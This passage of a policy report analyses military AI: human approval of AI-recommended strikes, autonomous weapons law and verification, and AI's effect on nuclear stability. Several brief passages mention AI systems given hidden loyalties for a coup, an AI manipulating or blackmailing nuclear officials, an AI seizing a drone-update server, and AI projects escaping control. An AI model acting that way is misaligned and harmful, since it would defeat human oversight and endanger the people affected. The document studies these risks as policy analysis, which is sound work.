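These figures may be misleading, because officers probably reviewed many of the targets before the war. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that US officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for several years, though they added hundreds of new locations in the weeks before the attack. If 20 reviewers had worked eight hours a day for four weeks, they could have spent about four and a half hours on each of 1,000 targets. Nobody outside the military knows whether the actual review time per target was closer to four hours or one minute.

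Early preparation does not solve the problem by itself. A careful analyst could have correctly called the Minab site a target when it was a military base. The final approver therefore needs only to find out what has changed since then, rather than repeat the whole review. A minute might be enough if the screen showed a recent image and a warning that public maps marked a school, but it would be far too short if the officer had to search for them.

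Central Command seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reports that the command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. This could help, as long as the checking software does not rely on the same outdated database.

### Lavender and the choice of a threshold

Israel's Lavender system raised the question of how long people spend on each approval. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972, citing six intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. It said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The sources also said the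 army knew the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time, which would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It said that Lavender was a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people soldiers could attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the claim about reviews lasting seconds was probably wrong. They say Lavender's use reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required before accepting a target. Much of the decision would still depend on one setting. Suppose a system scores 10,000 people at 90 or above out of 100, and another 8,000 between 80 and 89. A commander who lowers the threshold from 90 to 80 adds 8,000 people to the list without considering any of them individually. Human control then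 depends on how carefully analysts examine each new name, and the army has not published records that would show this.

### Planning, logistics and staff work

Delegation to AI also extends beyond firing weapons to tasks such as planning attacks. In a US Air Force experiment called DASH-2, AI tools produced ten plans of attack in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Some of the AI's plans would not have worked, but the Air Force says the software was about as accurate as people, whose plans also sometimes fail.

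Checking then becomes the slow part. If an officer spends a minute checking each of the ten plans, she saves only six of the 16 minutes. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Reading one company's solutions at a minute each would take her more than 100 hours. She would probably ask the software to pick the best few, which gives it another part of the decision.

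AI-drafted documents can also narrow a decision. Cloys's *From weeks to minutes* describes a tool that writes first drafts of flight-test plans and hazard analyses for Air Force engineers. An engineer can easily correct a hazard that the draft describes badly, but it is harder to notice one that the draft leaves out. The experiment with cadets did not measure this kind of omission.

An AI agent managing logistics could settle a commander's choice before she knows she has one. Suppose it sends all the spare tank tracks to one brigade because that brigade uses them fastest. Nobody would have thought to require human approval for such a routine delivery. A week later, the commander must decide which brigade will attack, and only one has enough working tanks. She still makes the decision, but the agent has left her only one realistic option.

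### The loss of human skill

An approver needs to know how to do the work to judge it, and people lose skills they stop using. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors in Poland who look for growths in the bowel. Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of examinations. After several months of using AI, they found one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it. The study was observational, so differences between patients may explain part of the fall.

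Armies could gradually lose the ability to choose targets without software. Today's senior targeting officers learned by doing the job themselves, but those of 2040 may have spent their careers approving software's work. There may also be too few of them to take over if an enemy disables the software. If 20 people are doing a job that used to take 2,000, they could do only about 1 percent of it by hand.

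The remedy takes time and money. Airlines still make pilots practise for failures they will probably never meet, and an army could make its officers choose targets without AI for a few days each month. Commanders under pressure to show faster targeting will be tempted to cancel those days.

### When orders need fewer people

The same reduction in staff removes a political safeguard. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that anyone trying to seize power has always needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate. AI that can do their work would let a small group seize power without them. The group might be a country's leaders, who openly deploy AI that obeys only them. It might also be insiders who secretly make AI systems loyal to themselves before others adopt them, or who have sole access to AI far more capable than anyone else's.

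Refusals to follow orders have stopped coups before. In August 1991, officers of the Soviet special forces unit Alpha refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed. If each person involved in carrying out an unlawful order has a 1 percent chance of refusing or reporting it, at least one person in a group of 2,000 almost certainly will, but the chance that anyone does in a group of 20 is only 18 percent.

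Soldiers' ability to refuse orders was never a reliable safeguard, because people do not decide independently of one another and whole armies have obeyed terrible orders. The argument that AI could remove this safeguard also concerns systems more capable than today's. Drones still need people to fuel and arm them, and controlling a targeting system does not by itself give a plotter control of a capital city.

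Davidson and colleagues suggest training AI to refuse to help with coups, checking models for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to the most capable systems among several institutions. People who worry about AI disagree about whether it should refuse orders. A model that rejects an unlawful order could be more reliable than a frightened conscript, but people who see AI itself as the threat may fear a weapon that decides for itself which orders to follow. The Pentagon also objects to suppliers building their own limits into AI systems. One compromise would be for the model to take no action on a disputed order and send it to a lawyer outside the chain of command.

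### What makes approval real

Approval gives a person control when four conditions hold. An inspector could check each of them, but very little of the information needed to do so is public for the Minab strike.

| Condition | What an inspector would look for | What is public about Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes spent on each file, and how many files the approver had that day | Only the total number of strikes |
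| Independent information | Evidence that the software did not select or summarise | Reports of a missed note, but not whether the approver could see it |
| Authority to refuse | Whether officers can say no without harm to their careers | Nothing |
| Record of refusals | How many recommendations officers refused, and why | Nothing |

Review time is the easiest to measure but also the easiest to misread, because a tired officer can leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it. Steven Feldstein, a former US diplomat now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review intelligence.

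The approver needs independent information because a second look at the same record repeats the same mistake. She also needs to know when the software is less reliable. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather. Newer versions are probably better, but an officer still cannot adjust her trust if her screen shows the same symbol in sunshine and in fog.

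A low refusal rate does not prove that approval is a formality, since good software should produce few bad recommendations. The refusal rate has to be compared with the software's error rate. If a random audit finds that 20 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, and officers refused only five of the 1,000, they approved at least 15 of the errors. An army could also test officers by adding false targets to the queue and blocking them before anyone could fire. Airports already test their staff this way, by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray scans.

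### The cost of slower review

People who hold the adoption view reply that delay can also do harm. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, said his staff used AI in the Iran war to turn Top Secret intelligence into a version that aircrews could receive. The AI took two or three seconds to do what would have taken people 20 to 30 minutes. According to C4ISRNET (2026), he said the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in 60 days. People supervised the process but did not approve each message.

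This is good evidence for sending warnings quickly, since a mistaken one usually just sends a crew on a needless detour. It is much weaker evidence for approving strikes quickly, because a mistake there can kill a classroom of children.

Whether a longer review of strikes saves lives on balance depends largely on whether the targets can move. Suppose officers spend an extra hour reviewing each of 100 strikes and prevent two wrong ones that would have killed 20 people each, saving 40 lives. If three of the targets are missile launchers that fire during that hour and kill 20 people each, the delay leads to 60 deaths. If all 100 targets are factories, none can escape and the delay does almost no harm. By the White House's count, about 1,450 of the targets in Iran were industrial sites, and the school at Minab was also a fixed site.

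Supporters can answer that surprise matters, because an enemy that survives the first night will hide what it can. That is a strong reason to finish the slow checks before a war begins, but it does not justify skipping a final check that a building still matches its file.

Speed may also achieve less than it seems to. O'Connor reports that by July Central Command had mostly run out of targets in Iran, yet the fighting was still going on in late November. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the pace of strikes with success.

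### What data would settle the dispute

The public record is too limited to show whether AI has made strikes more or less accurate. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven reduced harm to civilians. It describes a 2019 raid in Syria during which Maven detected a vehicle that US observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men on their way home from an olive press and maimed a third. The commander made the decision, but only because Maven had drawn attention to the vehicle.

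Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays Shabibi's figures from Somalia, which come from the monitoring group Airwars. In the two years before Maven arrived in Somalia in December 2017, Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths. In the next two years it recorded 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths, so deaths per strike rose from about 0.4 to 0.5. But Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia shortly before Maven arrived, and the Pentagon rarely says which strikes used AI, so nobody can use these figures to separate Maven's effect from that of the looser rules.

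Without revealing any targets, the Pentagon could publish how many recommendations Maven made in the Iran war, how many of them officers refused, how long officers typically took to decide, and how many approved targets later proved wrong. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results. Without those checks, he said, an army cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

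A trial could measure how much review helps. Experienced officers would judge 600 past targets, 60 of which contain a planted error, such as a barracks that has since become a school. Some officers would have two minutes for each target and others 20. A third group would write down their own judgement before seeing the software's assessment. If officers did nearly as well with two minutes as with 20, the adoption view would be right that long reviews waste time. If the 20-minute group caught 50 errors and the two-minute group caught ten, a commander who allowed only two minutes would know roughly how much less likely her officers were to catch an error. If officers with two minutes caught almost none, their approval would add little, and governments should apply the same limits to the whole system as to weapons that select targets themselves.

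## Can limits on autonomous weapons be defined, verified and kept?

For more than ten years, governments have discussed limits on weapons that select their own targets, but they have not agreed on which weapons those are. Defining them is difficult partly because software can carry out some steps of an attack while a person does the rest.

### How an autonomous attack works

An operator activates the weapon and sets its limits, such as an area, a time and a type of target. The weapon then searches the area with a camera, radar or other sensor. A recognition model scores how closely each object resembles the target. The software selects an object whose score is high enough, and the weapon steers towards it and detonates.

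Where an autonomous weapon searches can matter as much as the quality of its software. Suppose a drone's model recognises 95 percent of armoured vehicles and mistakes 1 percent of civilian vehicles for them. On a front-line road with 40 armoured vehicles and ten civilian ones, it would on average mark 38 correctly and mark a civilian vehicle once in every ten such searches. In a district with two armoured vehicles and 500 civilian ones, it would mark about two correctly and five wrongly.

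Some common weapons are hard to classify because people and machines divide these steps differently.

| Weapon | What a person decides | Why it is hard to classify |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Where to lay it | The victim sets it off, and it does not search for or recognise anything |
| Missile defence in automatic mode | When to switch it on, and what to protect | It fires by itself, but at missiles and aircraft, usually with someone watching |
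| Loitering munition that homes on radar | Where and for how long it circles | Nobody picks the individual radar, but its sensor can detect little else |
| Drone with terminal guidance | The individual target, on a video screen | Software steers the last stretch and may have to find the target again |

Terminal guidance is the hardest case. A pilot marks a truck on her screen, and the drone follows it by itself for the last few hundred metres. If the truck drives into a wood and two trucks come out, the software must either break off the attack or select one of them. A small change to the code can switch it from one behaviour to the other, and nobody could see the difference from outside.

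Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, defines them broadly as weapons that select and attack their own targets. Read literally, this definition might include landmines, but the directive exempts mines. It also treats a homing missile as only semi-autonomous if an operator has chosen the target or group of targets. In 2018, China proposed a much narrower definition, which covered only weapons that learn as they operate and that nobody can stop once they are launched. Almost no army would want such a weapon, so banning it would constrain armies very little.

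A workable rule probably needs a broad definition with named exceptions. U.S. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* takes this approach. It uses a definition like the Pentagon's but does not prohibit weapons that intercept incoming threats under human supervision.

### What Ukraine and Russia use

Pilots steer most attack drones in Ukraine by live video. Jamming can cut the radio link, and hills and buildings often block it as the drone descends towards its target. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, partly because of jamming. They still credited small drones with about two thirds of Russia's damaged and destroyed equipment.

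Terminal guidance lets a drone finish its attack after it loses its link to the operator. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise drones' success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Her figures come largely from people in Ukraine's armed forces and drone industry, not from a controlled trial, and those people may have described their better results.

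Suppose a drone costs $500 and hits its target 15 percent of the time, so each hit costs about $3,300. If a $100 guidance module raises the hit rate to 75 percent, each hit costs $800. The module would still lower the cost per hit if it raised the hit rate only to 19 percent.

By 2025 both sides in the Ukraine war were also countering jamming with drones that trailed a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and is immune to radio jamming. A person controls the drone until impact, so jamming does not by itself force an army to give up human control. But the cable adds weight, limits range and can snag or break.

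Terminal guidance usually leaves the choice of target to a person. Public evidence of attacks in which nobody chose the target is thin:

- United Nations experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used weapons including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, programmed to attack without a link to an operator. They did not establish that a drone had killed anyone while acting alone.
- In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had made attacks without human oversight on a small scale.
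- In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets by itself. The agency had an interest in the claim, and a drone's ability to do this does not show that its operators used it.

Investigators who recover a wrecked drone may learn which computer it carried, but they usually cannot tell whether a person chose its last target. Autonomous killing may therefore become common before anyone can prove that it has.

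### Why cheap numbers matter

Autonomous drones don't each need a pilot. If a flight takes 20 minutes, 30 pilots can make 90 attacks an hour. If the drones find their own targets and each takes a little under two minutes to launch, the same 30 people could launch 1,000 an hour.

Large numbers of cheap autonomous drones could help a small state defend itself against a larger neighbour. They could also let an armed group attack on a scale that once required an air force, because the parts are sold commercially and anyone can copy the software. The group would still need explosives, a way to assemble 1,000 drones without being noticed, and software that works in an unfamiliar place. Defenders can use cheap interceptors too, so attackers will not necessarily keep the advantage.

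Attacks could also become harder to attribute. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with 117 drones that its agents had hidden in lorries near the runways. Ukraine announced the operation, but another state might have kept quiet. Investigators can sometimes trace a piloted drone through its radio signals or mobile connection, but an autonomous one does not have to transmit anything. They could still examine the lorries and explosives and consider who gained from the attack. Following those clues may take weeks, though, and a government under attack may want to retaliate within hours.

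### Directive 3000.09

Since 2012, US Directive 3000.09 has required the Pentagon to design autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each shot. US officials have defended the word "appropriate" as flexible, because a ship facing 30 missiles needs different rules from a patrol in a town. But the phrase has lacked a clear definition, as Liang notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), so it is hard to say what would violate the directive.

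Under the January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. They check that the weapon will work in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts, and that it will stop or prompt an operator for instructions if it cannot stay within its commander's limits. Human-supervised defences for bases and crewed ships are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need.

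President Trump's June memorandum required the Pentagon to issue a new version of the directive by 3 September and to review it every year. The White House wanted the update to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command.

### The bills in Congress

A defence secretary can change a directive without asking Congress, so several senators tried to put the directive's contents into law. Under Kelly's bill, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to certify any weapon that can choose and attack targets without supervision before it entered service. Before certification, an independent team would try to jam and deceive the weapon, and testers would repeat their work after every "significant" software update. The bill would also require operators to keep practising manual target identification and would let them report faults without fear of reprisal.

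Kelly's amendment would leave the Pentagon considerable discretion. It would require human supervision and a way to stop an attack only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could argue that neither is practicable for a drone designed to fly through jamming, the condition in which armies most want autonomy. Small Wars Journal (2026) was therefore too confident in reporting that the amendment would block the removal of people from the chain of decisions leading to a strike.

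The retesting rule would be stronger but hard to apply. If a manufacturer updates its software every week and each test takes two weeks, troops will always have an uncertified version or an old one. Congress would have to decide which changes count as significant. U.S. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* is broader and would also set design and safety requirements for semi-autonomous weapons.

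In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of Kelly's bill into its draft of the annual defence bill, though Liang reports that most of the language came from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The draft would write the Pentagon's review process into law, require records of how a weapon selected its targets, and collect incident reports in one place, according to Breaking Defense (2026). It also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The testing office that would have to do much of this work faced a proposed budget cut of two thirds.

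The House version left more to the Pentagon but was broader in one respect. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it required the department to update its own directive and also called for guidelines on software that recommends targets or plans attacks. Such guidelines could cover a system like Maven, which falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon.

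On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text that merges the House and Senate versions. The merged bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections on autonomy in uncrewed ships, standards for autonomous defences against small drones, and deputy directors for the testing office. Both chambers still had to vote on it. For autonomous weapons, the important choice is whether to write detailed requirements into law, as the Senate did, or tell the Pentagon to write its own, as the House did, because a future secretary could undo only the Pentagon's requirements alone.

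### The Geneva conference

A US law would not bind Russia or China. The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Each of its five protocols regulates one kind of weapon. The parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision.

In October 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a new protocol (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution, which Løvold took as a sign of broad support for international controls (*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

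Support was also broad when the convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots headlined its count *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but the legal news service JURIST reported that these states supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The count also gives every state equal weight, including Panama and Russia.

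Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. The United States preferred voluntary rules. Supporters of a treaty replied that nobody wrote the laws of war with automated targeting in mind.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how supporters, who needed consensus, weakened their proposal step by step to win over the two countries. They replaced a "protocol" with an "instrument" that had both binding and non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the final night, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

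A group of government experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it is binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Løvold, whose newsletter is critical of the result, thinks states serious about limits must now pursue them elsewhere. The change of verb probably matters less than he suggests, because even under a mandate to "negotiate", Russia could have blocked the finished treaty in 2028. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" matters more, because the experts no longer start from an agreement that anything should be forbidden.

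Supporters could negotiate outside the convention and decide by majority vote. They would probably finish sooner, but the states that use the most drones might stay away.

### Inspecting software

Even willing governments would struggle to check one another. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares AI with the nuclear missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up in 1987. Two types of Soviet missile looked identical from the outside, but the treaty banned only one. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. The paper argues that AI has no equivalent measurement, and that methods for examining a model's internals are not yet reliable enough to convince experts everywhere.

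Autonomy is harder to inspect than a warhead because an army can add it to an existing drone by changing the software. Suppose a treaty requires a pilot to mark every target. An inspector could record a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and later compare it with the fingerprints of the software on randomly chosen drones. If an army had secretly converted 100 of its 1,000 drones, checking 30 at random would find at least one converted drone about 96 percent of the time.

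Inspectors could check a digital fingerprint of each drone's software against the approved version, but an army could reload that version before they arrived. At five minutes per drone, one technician could restore 100 drones overnight, and the army could convert them back the next day. A matching fingerprint also shows only that the software is the approved version, not how it will behave in a forest or in fog. Few armies would show their software to a rival, who might learn how to deceive it.

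Records of each attack would be more useful, because they could show when the operator marked the target and what the drone then hit. An army can keep such records for its own investigators, as Kelly's bill would require. They would be less help to foreign inspectors, who would have to trust that nobody had edited them. A drone that explodes destroys any record on board, and jamming may stop it from transmitting the record before then.

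Fujimoto and Benz accept that it may be too early for formal limits on military AI. They point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting what each side may own. For example, two governments could tell each other how their border drones behave when they lose contact. Neither could fully verify the other's answer, but a commander who saw a drone cross the border would know it might have lost contact rather than been sent to attack.

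### Comparing the limits

Inspectors have a better chance with limits that depend on a weapon's physical parts.

| Limit | What it can prevent | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Targets, such as radars only | Attacks on people and civilian vehicles | The sensor, if it can detect nothing else, but not what camera software is looking for |
| Area, such as ten square kilometres | Attacks in places the commander has not assessed | Where strikes landed, after the event |
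| Duration, such as 15 minutes | Attacks after the situation has changed | The battery or fuel tank, which sets a maximum |
| Numbers, such as 50 at once | Mass attacks, and one software fault repeated many times | Large drones and launchers, but hardly small drones in crates |

None of these limits is very effective alone. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and sees a strip 500 metres wide can search 12.5 square kilometres in 15 minutes, an area small enough for a commander to study beforehand. But 1,000 such drones could search 12,500 square kilometres in that time, so a limit on duration has to be combined with a limit on numbers or area.

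A limit on targets, such as a ban on autonomous attacks on people, would probably save the most lives where civilians are present. Armies would also be most tempted to break this limit, since infantry are among the main targets of small drones in Ukraine. An army could install a camera and a model to find tanks, then later retrain the model to find people. Compliance with a ban on attacking people would therefore depend mainly on orders, training and the fear of exposure.

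### Landmines and blinding lasers

The 1997 landmine treaty suggests that bans do not always need close inspection. States negotiated it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where the consensus rule had blocked a ban. More than 160 states joined and many destroyed their stocks, though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. The definition was simple because a mine set off by a person's weight is the same device whatever its owner intends.

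The landmine treaty has held less well among countries that fear invasion. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they would leave, citing the danger from Russia. These states had accepted the humanitarian argument for years but gave up the ban when they thought they might need mines. Autonomous drones could be useful to many more armies than mines are, so limits on them may be harder to keep.

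Blinding lasers are the more hopeful case, since governments banned them in 1995, before any army had used them widely. The CCW protocol forbids lasers designed to blind people permanently but allows those that measure distances or disable sensors. This sets a precedent for banning one use of a technology while allowing others. Armies gave up little under the ban, because they had many other ways to stop a soldier.

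Violations would be harder to prove for autonomous weapons than for laser weapons. Doctors could recognise a pattern of laser injuries among soldiers and publicise it. But an autonomous drone causes the same wounds as a piloted one, so an accused army can say that somebody was at the controls.

### Terms each side might accept

People who hold the adoption view could accept testing, incident reports and exceptions for defensive weapons, provided that these did not delay new software for long. Many would reject a ban on autonomous attacks if they expected Russia to ignore it. People who hold the restraint view think such testing is not enough. They would forbid autonomous weapons that attack people, even accurate ones, partly for the moral and legal reasons discussed earlier. Both sides could accept autonomous defences against missiles.

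People who hold the AI-threat view worry that if one server updates 100,000 drones, an AI or a person who takes control of that server could change all of them at once. A treaty about individual targets would not address this risk. Requiring physical access to each drone for updates would be a sensible limit, although it would slow the rapid improvements that Ukraine's army values. People who hold the institutional view would first ask whether the testing office has enough staff, since a certificate means little if nobody has time to examine the weapon.

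Governments could cheaply test their claims about whether limits on targeting software can be verified. Two allies could assemble 200 drones and secretly change the targeting software on 20 of them. Inspectors would try to find the altered drones, first with a month's notice and then with an hour's, while a separate team judged whether the inspectors had learned anything that would help an enemy deceive the software. If the inspectors found most of the altered drones without learning such secrets, treaty inspections would look practical. If they found only two or three, negotiators would do better to limit sensors, range and warheads, and leave the software to each country's own laws.

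Definitions also need to be tested. Lawyers and engineers from a dozen countries could each classify the same 50 real and invented weapons under a draft text, including the drone that loses its truck in a wood. If their answers differed widely, the experts in Geneva could see which words to fix before 2028.

Ukraine's strike records could help show whether software hits the right target more reliably than human pilots do. Analysts could compare attacks in which a pilot guided the drone to impact with attacks in which the software found the target again after losing it, under similar terrain, weather and jamming. If the software hit the wrong object more often than pilots did, armies would have a practical reason to make drones abort whenever they lose their target. If it did so less often, supporters of that rule would have only moral arguments for it.

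## Does AI make war between nuclear powers more likely?

Between nuclear powers, AI could do the most damage by influencing leaders' decisions rather than by firing weapons itself. It could make leaders fear a rival's technological lead, give them less time to decide in a crisis, or produce a false warning of attack.

Strategic stability means that no nuclear power has reason to strike first or to escalate in a crisis. It depends largely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. When both sides have it, neither gains by attacking first, and both can wait when a warning is unclear. But a country that expects to lose its weapons in a surprise attack has a reason to launch them early.

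The political scientist James Fearon, writing in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), uses North Korea to show how much nuclear weapons protect a weak country. North Korea has 7 percent as many people as the United States, and before the nuclear age it would have needed a powerful ally to survive a determined attack. Now its own nuclear arsenal makes an invasion too dangerous. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which depend on strength and skill, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. An AI lead that produced better tanks and drones would therefore not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival unless it could also stop the rival from retaliating.

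### Whether AI could expose every missile

A podcast interview by Rodriguez describes three ways to undo a second-strike capability. A country could find and destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences good enough to stop a retaliatory strike.

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering, expects AI and new sensors to end submarines' ability to move unseen. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) disagrees. He examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that the only application that improves detection is using AI to process passive sonar, which picks up a submarine's own noise. He expects gradual gains and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

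Sanchez's comparison is better evidence than Pruet and colleagues' assumption of a tenfold speed-up in undersea sensing, because Sanchez looked at particular technologies. But it is still a forecast over decades and cannot rule out a method nobody has thought of yet.

Missiles on trucks are more exposed. The essay *AI and ISR* cites researchers who think a moderately sized group of radar satellites could watch most of the likely deployment areas almost continuously. AI would help by searching the images faster than analysts could. An attacker would still have to tell launchers from decoys and hit the launchers before they moved.

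A disarming attack also has to succeed against every weapon at once. Suppose a country has four submarines at sea and 50 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each submarine and a 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher. If these chances are independent, the attacker destroys everything only about 5 percent of the time. On average, about three of the 54 survive, and a single submarine can destroy many cities.

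An attack on the command network is more worrying in one respect, because a single success could prevent all the weapons from being launched. Fearon answers that governments can isolate these networks from outside systems and use printed codes that no hacker can reach. He also expects the disruption to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before their owner regained control. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could manipulate or blackmail the officials in charge.

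Missile defence has a similar weakness because a country can overwhelm it with decoys or avoid it. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly in response to American missile defences. Such countermeasures preserve deterrence but can add new dangers. For example, a country that feared interference with its missiles in flight could program their targets in advance and cut off contact after launch, so nobody could call them back.

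Fearon's strongest argument is that nobody can rehearse a disarming attack. An AI might give a president an estimate of a 98 percent chance of success, but no record of past attacks could show whether such estimates were reliable. A deliberate attack outside a crisis therefore seems unlikely. A more realistic danger is that a state attacks out of fear during a crisis. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to fire.

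Uncertainty about hacking could make war less or more likely. Fearon thinks it might slightly favour peace, because a government that suspects an intruder may be inside its systems will hesitate to start a complicated operation. Rendall and colleagues warn that a government may fail to notice that a rival has already compromised its systems, and so enter a confrontation that both sides expect to win.

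### Attacking before a rival's lead grows

A country might also attack because it expects to be weaker later. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States took neither step, but AI could give leaders less time to get used to a rival's new power.

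A rough calculation shows why leaders' beliefs matter so much. Suppose they think there is a 10 percent chance that a rival's AI will leave their country defenceless. Bombing the rival's data centres would cut that to 4 percent but carry a 5 percent chance of nuclear war. If they consider the two disasters equally bad, bombing lowers the total risk from 10 to about 9 percent and looks barely worthwhile. If bombing would cut the first risk only to 6 percent, because the rival could rebuild, the total would rise to about 11 percent and they should hold back. Nobody could measure these figures well enough to know which case applies.

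Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that leaders would attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and many politicians will dismiss it as science fiction. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so either would take an enormous risk by attacking the other to stop what looks like ordinary computing. But American leaders risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think leaders might do so again if they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status China and the United States already dispute.

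### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using this danger as a deterrent. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, each state would know that rivals would sabotage any project that seemed likely to give it overwhelming power or to escape its control. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which an attack by either side would destroy both.

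They describe a ladder of possible responses:

- spying on a rival's AI developers
- secretly corrupting a model or making its chips fail more often
- openly using cyberattacks to disable data centres or their power plants
- bombing those sites
- attacking many data centres or threatening targets unrelated to AI

They think this deterrent already exists, because large data centres are easy to attack and hard to protect. Burying one could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the project's cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. To keep the stand-off stable, they want states to explain their escalation ladders to one another, build data centres far from cities and accept inspections.

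The scheme depends on governments seeing what their rivals are doing. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show whether its chips are running a shopping service or training a military model. AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in the Perry World House collection, also doubts that outside signals could reveal this. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spies could learn a great deal by breaking into developers' phones or workplace messages. They also suggest that an AI inspector could examine a project on site and report only whether it broke the rules. Spying may work against a company with thousands of employees but would be less reliable against a small secret project. Inspection would require a rival to trust the AI inspector.

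States would also have to agree on what justifies sabotage. The proposal's clearest candidate is fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people. But developers are automating this work gradually. A government might see a threat when AI does half of the research, while its rival sees no threat until AI does all of it. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to distinguish dangerous projects from everyday services, but they do not give a measurable threshold.

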